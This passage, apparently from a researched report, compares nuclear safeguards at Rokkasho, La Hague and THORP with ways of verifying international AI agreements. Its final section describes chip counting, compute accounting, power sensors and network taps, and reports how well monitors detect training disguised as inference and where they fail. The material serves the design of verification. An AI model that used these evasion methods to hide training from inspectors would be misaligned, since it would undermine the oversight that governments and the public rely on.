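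| The IAEA, the state and the operator | 5 | Signals from 80 less important vessels; neutron detectors on the gloveboxes; equipment for measuring hulls |

The parties divided up the measuring equipment on the tanks. For the 12 most important vessels, the inspectors have their own authenticated pressure gauges, which measured volume to within 0.05 percent during testing. That is an excellent result, though it does not include errors in sampling or in the laboratory. For the other 80, the signal from the operator's gauge splits in two, and one branch goes to the inspectors' cabinet.

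Most of the plant's safeguards systems had little or no authentication in their original design, so the IAEA and its partners had to add it after installation, which raised the total cost significantly. For example, the operator owns the sampling system, so the inspectors had to install their own detectors along the tubes to track their jugs. The detectors also record how long each trip takes. A jug should cover 400 meters in 20 seconds, so it would arrive late if someone stopped it to swap the contents.

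In one case, the inspectors had planned to share the operator's equipment for measuring plutonium in drums of low-level waste, but they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. They now use a cheaper separate instrument, a gamma detector on a trolley, to check randomly chosen drums, which takes about 15 minutes a drum.

After this experience Ehinger and Johnson "highly recommended" that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. They write that it might have been more practical and less expensive for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, because there would have been less to authenticate. This nearly reverses the forum's advice, but they accept that a plant's physical limits will always make some sharing necessary. Elsewhere in the same history they suggest considering joint use to spread the cost.

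Their evidence also doesn't separate the two causes of the extra expense, which were sharing the instruments and leaving authentication until late. Ehinger and Johnson say that early discussions and proper tests of the systems' weak points would have avoided the retrofitting. Sharing might have been affordable if the designers had planned for it from the beginning, but most of Rokkasho's systems were not designed that way, so we can't tell from the plant's experience.

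The plant's operator gives a different account in *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, which describes signal splitting as an established way of giving inspectors the information they need. According to the paper, the operator studied how to build inspection requirements into the process to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining equipment. The paper treats this as an early form of designing for safeguards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority also describes the arrangement favorably, noting that the IAEA authenticates what it takes from the operator's equipment.

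Both accounts could be right, because splitting a signal saves work for the operator and adds work for the inspectors. The operator doesn't have to fit and maintain a second set of tubes and gauges in crowded, shielded cells, but the inspectors have to prove that the signal is genuine, and prove it again whenever somebody replaces a part. Neither side gives figures that would let an outsider compare the savings with the expense. The operator also has a commercial interest in keeping other people's equipment in its plant to a minimum, while Johnson had spent years dealing with the consequences of sharing.

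Rokkasho's actual arrangement was a sensible compromise, with separate gauges on the most important tanks and shared signals on the rest. But even the separate gauges connect to the operator's tubes, so when air collected under the sheaths in the input tank, a second gauge on the same tubes would have given the same wrong reading.

The IAEA's inspectors also share nearly everything with the Japanese state. The IAEA and Japan have run the on-site laboratory together since 2005. They analyze some samples jointly and others separately, and each evaluates the results for itself. Sharing saves money, but it also makes Japan's inspectors very familiar with the IAEA's equipment.

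### Turning the experience into guidance

Rokkasho's problems contributed to a wider effort to promote "safeguards by design", or planning for inspection from the first stages of a plant's design. Lockwood and colleagues call it an old idea that nobody had applied broadly or systematically. In October 2008 the IAEA held a workshop on how a plant's design could make inspection easier. The same year, the US Department of Energy commissioned a team from its national laboratories to study the subject, drawing on lessons from former IAEA inspectors. The department also sponsored Ehinger and Johnson's history.

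In December 2010, about 100 people from 13 countries met in Washington to work out advice for four kinds of nuclear facility, including reprocessing plants. Tomonori Iwamoto of Japan Nuclear Fuel explained how the equipment at Rokkasho addressed LASCAR's main technical findings. The organizers intended the working groups' reports to help the IAEA write its own guides.

By then, a state had to send design information as soon as it decided to build a plant, and at least 180 days before construction began. The old deadline had been six months before the plant started operating. The new rule would have helped at Tokai, but it would not have solved the contract problem at Rokkasho, where the operator bought the basic design six years before construction. Participants at the meeting recognized that designers and inspectors would have to talk earlier than the rule required, so those talks would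 have to be voluntary.

They also identified one reason designers often didn't know what inspectors wanted. The IAEA keeps its safeguards approaches for individual plants confidential, and it had published little general advice. In December 2019 it filled part of this gap with *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, an introductory guide for designers and operators. The guide has sections on authentication, data collection and lessons learned, all of which had caused problems at Rokkasho. One of its stated aims is to avoid "costly and time consuming retrofits".

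All five LASCAR states and the European Commission helped prepare the guide, as did China and South Korea, which had not been members of the forum. The guide appeared 27 years after LASCAR's report, so anyone who designed a reprocessing plant in between had to learn from specialist papers or from the people involved.

Like LASCAR's report, the guide is not binding, although a state may write parts of it into its own regulations. Its success therefore depends on persuading companies that early planning is worth the trouble, and some had doubts. At the 2010 meeting, Peter Friend of the enrichment company URENCO said that operators would naturally resist new safeguards equipment that might raise their costs or delay construction, since many of their competitors had no international inspections. Jeremy Whitlock of Atomic Energy of Canada warned that companies worried about requirements that kept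 growing after work started.

Rokkasho gives some support to both sides. Its operator paid for late changes that earlier planning could have prevented, which is a good argument for safeguards by design. But the IAEA's requirements were unsettled when the designers needed them, as Whitlock's companies feared. Participants wanted specific cases showing how much time and money early planning had saved, but Ehinger and Johnson's history describes several expensive mistakes without giving the cost of any.

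### A plant that has not opened

Japan Nuclear Fuel originally aimed to finish Rokkasho in 1997, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). The plant has never operated commercially, and a Japan Times article reproduced in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) shows that it was still unfinished in September 2026.

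The official completion date is the end of March 2027. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has already postponed completion 27 times. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, as saying in May that it "will definitely be delayed" again. The national government said the deadline had not changed. In June, the company estimated in a progress report that preparing an amended application for design approval would take three to four months. That would leave about half a year for the regulator's decision and the remaining work.

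The published reasons for the delays concern engineering and safety rather than safeguards. The tests of 2006 to 2008 revealed problems with sealing waste in glass. Japan introduced new safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The most recent postponement, in August 2024, came largely from a review of the plant's earthquake resistance, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). By July 2024, construction was about 99 percent complete and the tests with spent fuel about 96 percent complete, according to Aomori Prefecture (2024).

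Reprocessing will not start as soon as the plant is complete. Japan Nuclear Fuel's provisional operating plan of January 2026 calls for the plant to increase reprocessing gradually.

| Fiscal year | Spent fuel | Plutonium recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | None |
| 2027 | 70 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes |
| 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| 2029 | 90 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes |
| 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

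Even in 2030 the plant would run at only half its design capacity. Its safeguards have been through test runs but have never been used while the plant separated about 8 tonnes of plutonium year after year, which is the problem LASCAR met to solve. Low output makes the accounts easier to check. With a 1 percent error, the detectable loss would be about 20 kg in fiscal 2027 and 105 kg in 2030, compared with 263 kg at full capacity, not counting errors in the inventories.

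But the plan calls for a lot of stopping and starting, including six months without reprocessing in 2029. Iwamoto told the 2010 meeting that monitoring the process might be less effective during startups and shutdowns. If so, the first few years could be a hard test of the monitoring, even though the plant is handling less plutonium.

The inspectors also haven't had to work around a commercial schedule. An operator with customers waiting will be more reluctant to pause for a sample or repeat a measurement than one running tests, and the inspectors' ten-day checks and short-notice visits will compete with production. The accounts also still need work. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that Japan and the IAEA have jointly audited the operator's accounting and chemical analysis, and that they will keep following up on improvements after commercial operation begins.

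The plant and its equipment are getting older. Japan Nuclear Fuel, the operator, said in a February 2026 presentation that it still had to connect new safety equipment to the existing systems. Inspectors will need to check whether those changes affect the design they verified before 2006. If reprocessing starts in late 2027, safeguards will have been in place at Rokkasho for more than 21 years. Many of the people who calibrated the tanks and traced the pipes will probably have retired or moved on by then, and their successors will have to rely on their records.

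## Applying the advice at the British and French plants

The UP3 plant at La Hague, in Normandy, is a close counterpart to Rokkasho. It has the same design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and Japan bought Rokkasho's basic design from a French firm. Yet the IAEA spent 15 years preparing to inspect every stage at Rokkasho, while at UP3 it took part only where workers unload and store the spent fuel, before the plutonium goes into solution. According to *Safeguards for radioactive wastes from spent fuel reprocessing at UP3*, Euratom had covered the rest of the plant since UP3 started up in 1989.

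### Why the inspectors differed

The difference was legal, because France and Britain are nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA could inspect only what they volunteered. Ehinger and Johnson mention older plants, the French one at Marcoule and the early British ones, which served weapons programs and had little or no IAEA inspection.

| Plant | Host state's duty to the IAEA | Who inspected the separation of plutonium |
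|---|---|---|
| UP3, France | Voluntary offer only | Euratom |
| THORP, Britain | Voluntary offer only | Euratom; the operator says the IAEA was present too |
| Wackersdorf, West Germany | Safeguards on all nuclear material | Nobody, but it would have been Euratom and the IAEA |
| Rokkasho, Japan | Safeguards on all nuclear material | The IAEA, with Japan's own inspectors |

The large plant that West Germany planned at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, would have made the best comparison. West Germany had no nuclear weapons, and IAEA and Euratom inspectors already worked together there at Karlsruhe. Wackersdorf would have shown how the two inspectorates shared the work at a large plant when both had full rights. West Germany abandoned the project in 1989, the year after LASCAR first met.

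Euratom's inspection was a substitute backed by strong legal powers. The safeguards chapter of its treaty, in *Provisions for the encouragement of progress in the field of nuclear energy*, gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. If a company refuses, the European Commission, which employs the inspectors, can seek an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. The Commission must also approve the chemical process a reprocessing plant will use, as far as safeguards require. It can punish a company directly, with penalties ranging from a warning to putting the company under outside administration for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material. The IAEA deals with governments and has no such power over a company.

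But the two inspectorates check for different things. Euratom checks that nobody diverts material from the use its owner declared, and the Euratom treaty exempts material that a state is processing for defense. The IAEA checks that a country like Japan makes no nuclear weapons. France and Britain already had them, so inspecting their civilian plants could only show that the plutonium there stayed in civilian use.

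### Planning that came before the forum's report

UP3 had been running for three years when LASCAR reported, so it can't have followed the report's advice. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield was also well under way. Its design began in the late 1970s and its construction in 1985 (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, 2006). The two plants are better evidence of what companies and Euratom had worked out for themselves, and their experts presumably took some of this to the forum.

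The main result at UP3 was the plant's division into four material balance areas, each with its own plutonium account. According to the paper on the plant from its operator, COGEMA, and NUSYS in Paris, this made inspection fit better with the way the plant ran. If the boundary between two areas falls where the operator already measures each batch, inspectors can use that point without asking for an extra stop. Separate accounts also narrow down where a loss occurred. But every boundary needs a good measurement, and each measurement adds error.

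The same paper found that thinking about safeguards early had helped identify places where inspection could be simpler without becoming less effective. The claim is modest, and the published summary gives no figure for the savings. The operator also had an interest in simpler inspection.

THORP was larger, with a design capacity of 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year containing up to 12 tonnes of plutonium. It typically had five balance areas, and the operator stopped the plant at least every six months to measure the material in them. In *Safeguards by Design*, British Nuclear Fuels says it took safeguards fully into account at THORP from an early stage. But *THORP: The lessons for safeguards* (1993), which the company wrote with Euratom and the British government, reports six years of close work between company and inspectorate. That work must have begun around 1987, two years after construction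 started. The company may well have made its own provision for inspectors before it talked to them in detail.

### What the operators said in 1997

The 1997 joint paper by Howsley and colleagues gives the fullest account of how the operators of Sellafield, La Hague, Tokai and Rokkasho judged the results. They called the approach "safeguards in depth" and contrasted it with the older method, which treated a plant as a black box and compared what went in with what came out.

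Howsley and colleagues wrote that, under the new approach, inspectors received design information from the conceptual stage onward. They could go anywhere in the process unless safety or radiation prevented it. Readings reached their on-site offices over a protected network, and both La Hague and Sellafield had laboratories for the inspectors' samples. At MELOX, a French factory that makes plutonium fuel, inspectors could choose any material in the process to identify, weigh and measure. The companies also trained inspectors to understand their equipment.

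Howsley and colleagues concluded that LASCAR's findings had been "borne out in reality". Elsewhere they wrote that the approach at existing plants was consistent with those findings. This claim is easier to defend, since much of the approach was older than the report. They were also very confident that all this information would let inspectors clearly observe any abnormal condition in the process, and that the inspectors' near-constant presence meant anomalies could be found and resolved quickly. Those expectations were tested eight years later, when a pipe broke at THORP.

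### The leak at THORP

On 20 April 2005, workers using a remote camera found a pool of dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed cell. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, investigated and found that 83,000 liters had escaped, containing 22,000 kg of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* (2007). That much plutonium is 20 significant quantities. The leak began before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, so it went unnoticed for about eight months. The IAEA's detection goal for unseparated plutonium is three months.

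The pipe fed one of the two input accountancy tanks. To measure the solution accurately, the operator weighed the whole tank, which hung from load cells above the shielding. Late in the design, engineers removed the blocks that kept the tank from swaying, because they worried about earthquake loads. They judged this safe because they assumed operators would stir only a full tank, for three hours at a time. From 1996 the operators stirred for longer and with the tank partly empty. Burrows and colleagues explain that the operators wanted to find out whether more stirring would make the accountancy measurements more accurate. The extra stirring made the tank swing further, and metal fatigue eventually broke the pipe, causing the leak.

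The position of the break also mattered because the solution escaped just before its first measurement. The accounts for the rest of the plant therefore could not reveal the loss, however often the operator closed them. Only the shipper-receiver difference could, which is the difference between the fuel's contents according to reactor records and the amount measured in the tank.

Nuclear Engineering International published a timeline from the report by the operator's board of inquiry. A campaign here is a run of one customer's fuel, and a sump is a low point in the cell floor where leaked liquid collects.

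| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Shipper-receiver difference of 0.59 percent for one campaign, against a normal limit of 0.45 | Work continued |
| 28 August 2004 | Sump sample with 50 g of uranium per liter | A computer link was down, and nobody entered the faxed result until the leak came to light |
| November 2004 | 9 g per liter in a neighboring sump | No sign that anyone acted |
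| 15 January 2005 | Sump level jumps 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | No sign that anyone acted |
| February 2005 | 61 g per liter in the neighboring sump | No sign that anyone acted |
| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3 percent for the next campaign | Staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9 and 9 percent | Managers ordered a camera inspection |

The first clear accountancy signal therefore came on 17 March, 34 days before the discovery. The plant's system could hardly have produced it much sooner. The campaign had run from 9 September to 29 January, and Livens and Bodel note in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the calculations could take more than a month after a campaign ended. Plutonium that leaked in September could not appear in a finished account until March.

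### Why nobody acted sooner

The sumps should have contained no uranium, and the board of inquiry thought that only a significant leak could explain the sample results. But everyone it interviewed had believed that a loss this large must be a paperwork error, not a leak. They still saw THORP as "new" after 11 years. The safeguards staff had some excuse in March, since early figures for the following campaign looked normal. They asked for a recheck and sped up the remaining calculations, but operations managers did not know how worried they were. Managers who had not heard the reason for the requested camera inspection postponed it until after the weekend.

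Operators no longer trusted the equipment meant to detect leaks. Livens and Bodel report that the sump's level gauge had been in a "low" alarm state 85 percent of the time since 2000, so operators had got used to ignoring it. The gauge was also reading falsely low, and when staff reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 meters. A smaller leak in 1998 had led to 28 recommendations, mostly about the sumps, their samples and these gauges, but nobody kept a record of whether the plant had carried them out.

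The most telling evidence for safeguards was in the control system's records, which showed a growing gap between the volume of solution leaving one tank and the volume arriving in the accountancy tank. Solution monitoring is meant for comparing such transfers, but the operators did not routinely look at these records. Burrows and colleagues, who worked for the operator and its American affiliate, say the gap would have been noticeable only once the leak was large, close to the time it was discovered. That is hard to reconcile with the board's timeline, which dates the major break to 15 January. Software that compared the two tanks automatically might have raised an alarm up to three months earlier.

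Nobody diverted any plutonium. It never left the sealed cell, and the operator had pumped it back into tanks by June. The incident undercuts the 1997 claim that abnormal conditions would be obvious, though it doesn't show that anyone could have stolen 160 kg. The genuine readings sat in the plant's systems for months, whereas a thief would have falsified the records. A smaller loss would have been even harder to see. If the normal limit of 0.45 percent also applied to plutonium, it would have allowed a difference of 54 kg a year at THORP's full capacity.

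The leak does not reflect especially well on the inspectors either. Burrows and colleagues write that both Euratom and the IAEA had a continuous presence at THORP, with their own instruments and samples, although this does not establish that the IAEA covered the cell that leaked. According to the published accounts, the operator's accountancy staff discovered the leak.

### What the law added

The safety regulator prosecuted the operator, which pleaded guilty and paid a £500,000 fine plus costs. THORP did not get permission to restart until January 2007. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) gave the company a warning, the lightest of the Euratom treaty's four penalties, over its accounting and reporting across Sellafield, including THORP. The Commission said it had not found any actual loss or diversion of material.

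Even the warning had no immediate legal force, because the company appealed to the EU's court in April 2006 and an appeal suspends the penalty. The two sides then put the case on hold and negotiated a program of improvements. The Commission withdrew the warning in August 2009, satisfied that the company had done what was necessary, according to its official summary in Polish (*Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r*, 2010). Euratom's authority over the company worked slowly, but it gave the company a reason to negotiate.

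Britain later changed inspectorates without any technical reason. THORP stopped reprocessing in November 2018, according to the British government's *V009 decision document*, and Britain then left both the EU and Euratom. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield inspection ID 53216* (2024) describes a check on the accounts for THORP's fuel store under British regulations of 2019. In *Sellafield inspection ID 53220* (2024), the same office looked for evidence that the plant's declared design information was updated as its operation changed. LASCAR had wanted such checks to continue throughout a plant's life, and at THORP they have continued after reprocessing ended and Britain left Euratom. But a national regulator now carries them out, which gives other countries less assurance than an international body would.

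Technical methods spread fairly easily among these plants, because the companies knew one another's plants and the methods saved them some trouble. Sellafield, La Hague and Rokkasho all acquired on-site laboratories for inspectors, unattended instruments and ways of drawing on the operator's own signals. The IAEA's right to use those methods throughout the process did not spread with them. However good Euratom's instruments were, someone in Seoul or Beijing could not rely on the IAEA to verify the plutonium separated at UP3. France would first have had to accept the same duty as Japan, or at least make a commitment like the one Britain and the United States had made for their centrifuge plants in 1983, and LASCAR had no mandate to ask for one.

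## What inspectors could measure at an AI data center

An AI data center holds thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for training and running AI models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer users' questions. The same chips can do both, so an inspector walking through the building could count the machines but not tell what they were calculating. Inspectors at reprocessing plants have a similar problem with liquids.

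Two surveys describe most of the measurements that researchers have proposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from what governments might want to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from six sources of evidence: security features built into chips, taps on the network, sensors for physical quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

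### What an agreement might limit

A cap on the number of chips would be the simplest limit to check, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. Governments could instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The United States temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). To check a limit like this, inspectors would have to add up the operations used to train one model, possibly at several sites.

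An agreement could also allow only certain kinds of work, such as inference with approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checking that training runs stay under a size limit is arguably harder than checking that there is no training, but a limit would let some training continue.

Another possibility is to limit how companies divide their computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the share used to make models more capable falls from 66 percent to 20 percent.

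### Counting the chips

Chips are separate items, so inspectors could use methods that already work for fuel assemblies and cans of plutonium powder. They could visit a site, count its chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden building may be hard to find.

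Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places, since a distant chip cannot reply as quickly as a nearby one. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. This method would avoid a visit and might reveal only the chip's general location, but Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would first need better protection for the key.

Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may also have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several data centers. Even with a perfect count at the largest sites, inspectors would learn little about a training run spread over many small ones.

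### Accounting for the hours

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they also know how many hours of work those chips could have done. The operator would keep a register of what each chip did, and inspectors would check it. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The calculation resembles the one for MUF:

Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified work − verified idle time

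The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a published study. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours, and inspectors can explain all but 1 percent, or 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the unexplained hours are enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At that rate, the unexplained hours would take more than three years to add up to 10^26 operations. At a site with a million chips, they would take about four months.

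An error of 1 percent may be optimistic. Dean and Larsen, who propose that companies keep detailed logs of every workload, argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. That figure does not come from a working system. The table shows how much difference the larger error makes.

| Unexplained share | Time to reach 10^26 operations with 100,000 chips | With 1 million chips |
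|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 39 months | 4 months |
| 6 percent | 6 months | 19 days |

These times assume that every unexplained hour went into the same hidden training run. At an honest site, many of the hours would probably come from crashed jobs, broken chips and bad records, just as the MUF can have innocent causes. The times also depend on the assumed chip speed. The Nvidia A100, an older chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured, has a peak of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second in a common number format, so a site full of A100s would take at least three times as long.

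Unlike plutonium, computation leaves no material that inspectors can measure again later. Most of the plutonium missing from Tokai's fuel plant was still in the gloveboxes, and the plutonium that leaked at THORP was still in the cell. A chip that has finished a calculation looks the same as one that sat idle. The results may survive, but the operator can copy or delete them. If the operator kept the inputs, inspectors could rerun a job to check whether it gives the declared result, but this wouldn't show that the chips spent the disputed hours on it.

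Inspectors would therefore have to collect most of their evidence while the work was happening. If all the monitoring at the 100,000-chip site failed for eight hours, 800,000 chip-hours would go unrecorded, which is more than the gap allowed for the whole month in the 1 percent example.

### What each device would record

Inspectors would need evidence about the work itself to explain the hours, and this is also the information companies most want to protect. The table compares the main options and is based mostly on Baker and colleagues' survey.

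| Method | What it records | What it could expose | How both sides could trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | Electricity used by a chip, a rack or a whole site | How busy the site is; detailed readings can also reveal a model's design | Inspectors control the sensor, and both sides examine it before installation |
| Network tap | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Weights, code and users' messages | Both sides vet the device, which gives inspectors only coded fingerprints of the data |
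| Re-running declared work | Whether a job gives the declared result | The model, its data and its code | Both sides guard the computers that repeat the job, and inspectors receive only the findings |
| Features inside the chip | A log of the chip's own activity | Potentially everything the chip does | Both sides examine the chip's design and manufacture |

Features inside the chips could provide the most detail, but Baker and colleagues warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. A site might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Sensors and some network taps could be added to existing data centers.

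Operators already collect readings from their chips, such as temperature and power, and software can use them to recognize training. But inspectors get the readings through software that the operator controls. Copying figures from the operator's computer at a reprocessing plant has the same weakness, which explains much of the interest in separate power sensors.

### Testing power sensors on a real chip

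Two studies from late 2026 tested such sensors on an Nvidia H200 accelerator. Amodo Design, a company that offers researchers chips with measuring equipment attached, hosted the hardware for both. The sensor was a coil clamped around the chip's power cables that detected the changing magnetic field from the current, without needing readings from the chip itself.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. They used some of the recordings to teach software to distinguish training, inference and everything else. On models absent from those recordings, the software was right 97 percent of the time. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

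Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they tested detection software prepared with recordings of the other three. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

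A different approach is to record the permitted work and flag anything that doesn't resemble it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings. The software was given no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

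This is a strong result for one chip running one small model. Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips at once or a site with many different models. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and less than half an hour was inference. There were no false alarms during inference, but that period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

Even the observed false alarm rate would be unmanageable at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor, and each sensor produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the signals before investigating.

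The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor gave an alarm for almost the whole time the chip was idle. With a reference made from a few minutes of work on one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would notice false alarms like these, but other flaws in the reference can make the monitor miss training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, repeat them over several sessions and later test the monitor with known training. Inspectors at Rokkasho watched the operator calibrate its tanks for much the same reason.

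An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans.

### Measuring a whole site

Metering the site's main power supply would take far less equipment than putting a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, many chips calculate together and then exchange their results, usually about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the cycle as its speed drifts.

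The software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take only two readings a second. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise in the study. In small training experiments, that disguise roughly doubled the computing needed at best and almost quadrupled it at worst.

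These results come from simulated power readings. Other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The method would still suit an agreement that banned large training runs at a site, because inspectors would need to recognize the run but not measure its size.

Power is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues found that one operation on an A100 could use from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format, but even within one format the energy varied by a factor of two.

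Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power reading could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip handles some formats faster than others.) This is an upper bound, but in one test case they could hide at least 41 percent. A power meter alone would therefore be almost useless for enforcing a limit on operations.

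The bound fell to 5.9 percent when Kimpson and colleagues assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and that the operator accepted several other restrictions. This is a large improvement but still about six times the 1 percent in the illustration. They also assumed a perfect meter and took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory but would not satisfy an inspector.

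### Network taps and trusted computers

Chips working on the same training run must exchange a lot of data, while a text answer to a user contains very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what a site can do. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a slow connection to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check this without access to the company's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

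Some proposals go further and keep evidence of all data entering or leaving the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device on the links between a data center and the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

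Later, inspectors could pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, where computers would confirm that it matched the hashes and repeat the declared work. Inspectors would learn whether the records were accurate without reading them. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling would be much less likely to reveal a violation involving only a few records.

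The operator also has to be sure that the device isn't sending company secrets to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues would use a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, to give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator could recalculate each hash and confirm that the device had sent nothing else. This is signal splitting, as at Rokkasho, but in the other direction. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

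The device would make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but would not detect the work directly. Someone would also have to watch for hidden cables and transmitters. The operator would have to store its data for as long as the agreement required, which could be expensive at a busy site.

Re-running the work raises a harder problem of trust, because the computers that do it need the company's model, data and code. Both surveys suggest a small, separate cluster that each side could physically secure. It would resemble the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho, but it might receive a model worth stealing rather than a small sample of plutonium. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order". Repeating an AI calculation also doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

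### How much of this exists

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research and development. But they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, attached to existing chips, in less than two years. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that the technical methods could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. They listed network taps, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and the trusted clusters among the unfinished work.

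Since then, the clearest progress has been with power sensors, which researchers have now tested on real chips, though only one chip at a time. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network device in detail, but no working model exists. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so the lack of a prototype probably has more to do with the size of the field than with the price. In the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes the people developing the technology as a small group of engineers. Lui names Amodo among those working on ways to check that a site does only inference.

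The tools were still not ready for use in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert. The review concludes that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Counting chips, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers require much less new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well interviews and whistleblower protections would work against a determined government.

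### A limit that loses its meaning

Better instruments would not solve every problem with a limit on training. The amount of computing needed to train an AI model of a given capability shrinks every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

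At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The last figure is close to the monthly gap at the 100,000-chip site in the illustration. Today, that gap would take more than three years to add up to enough operations to train the model. In two years, it would take about a month, or about three days at a site with a million chips.

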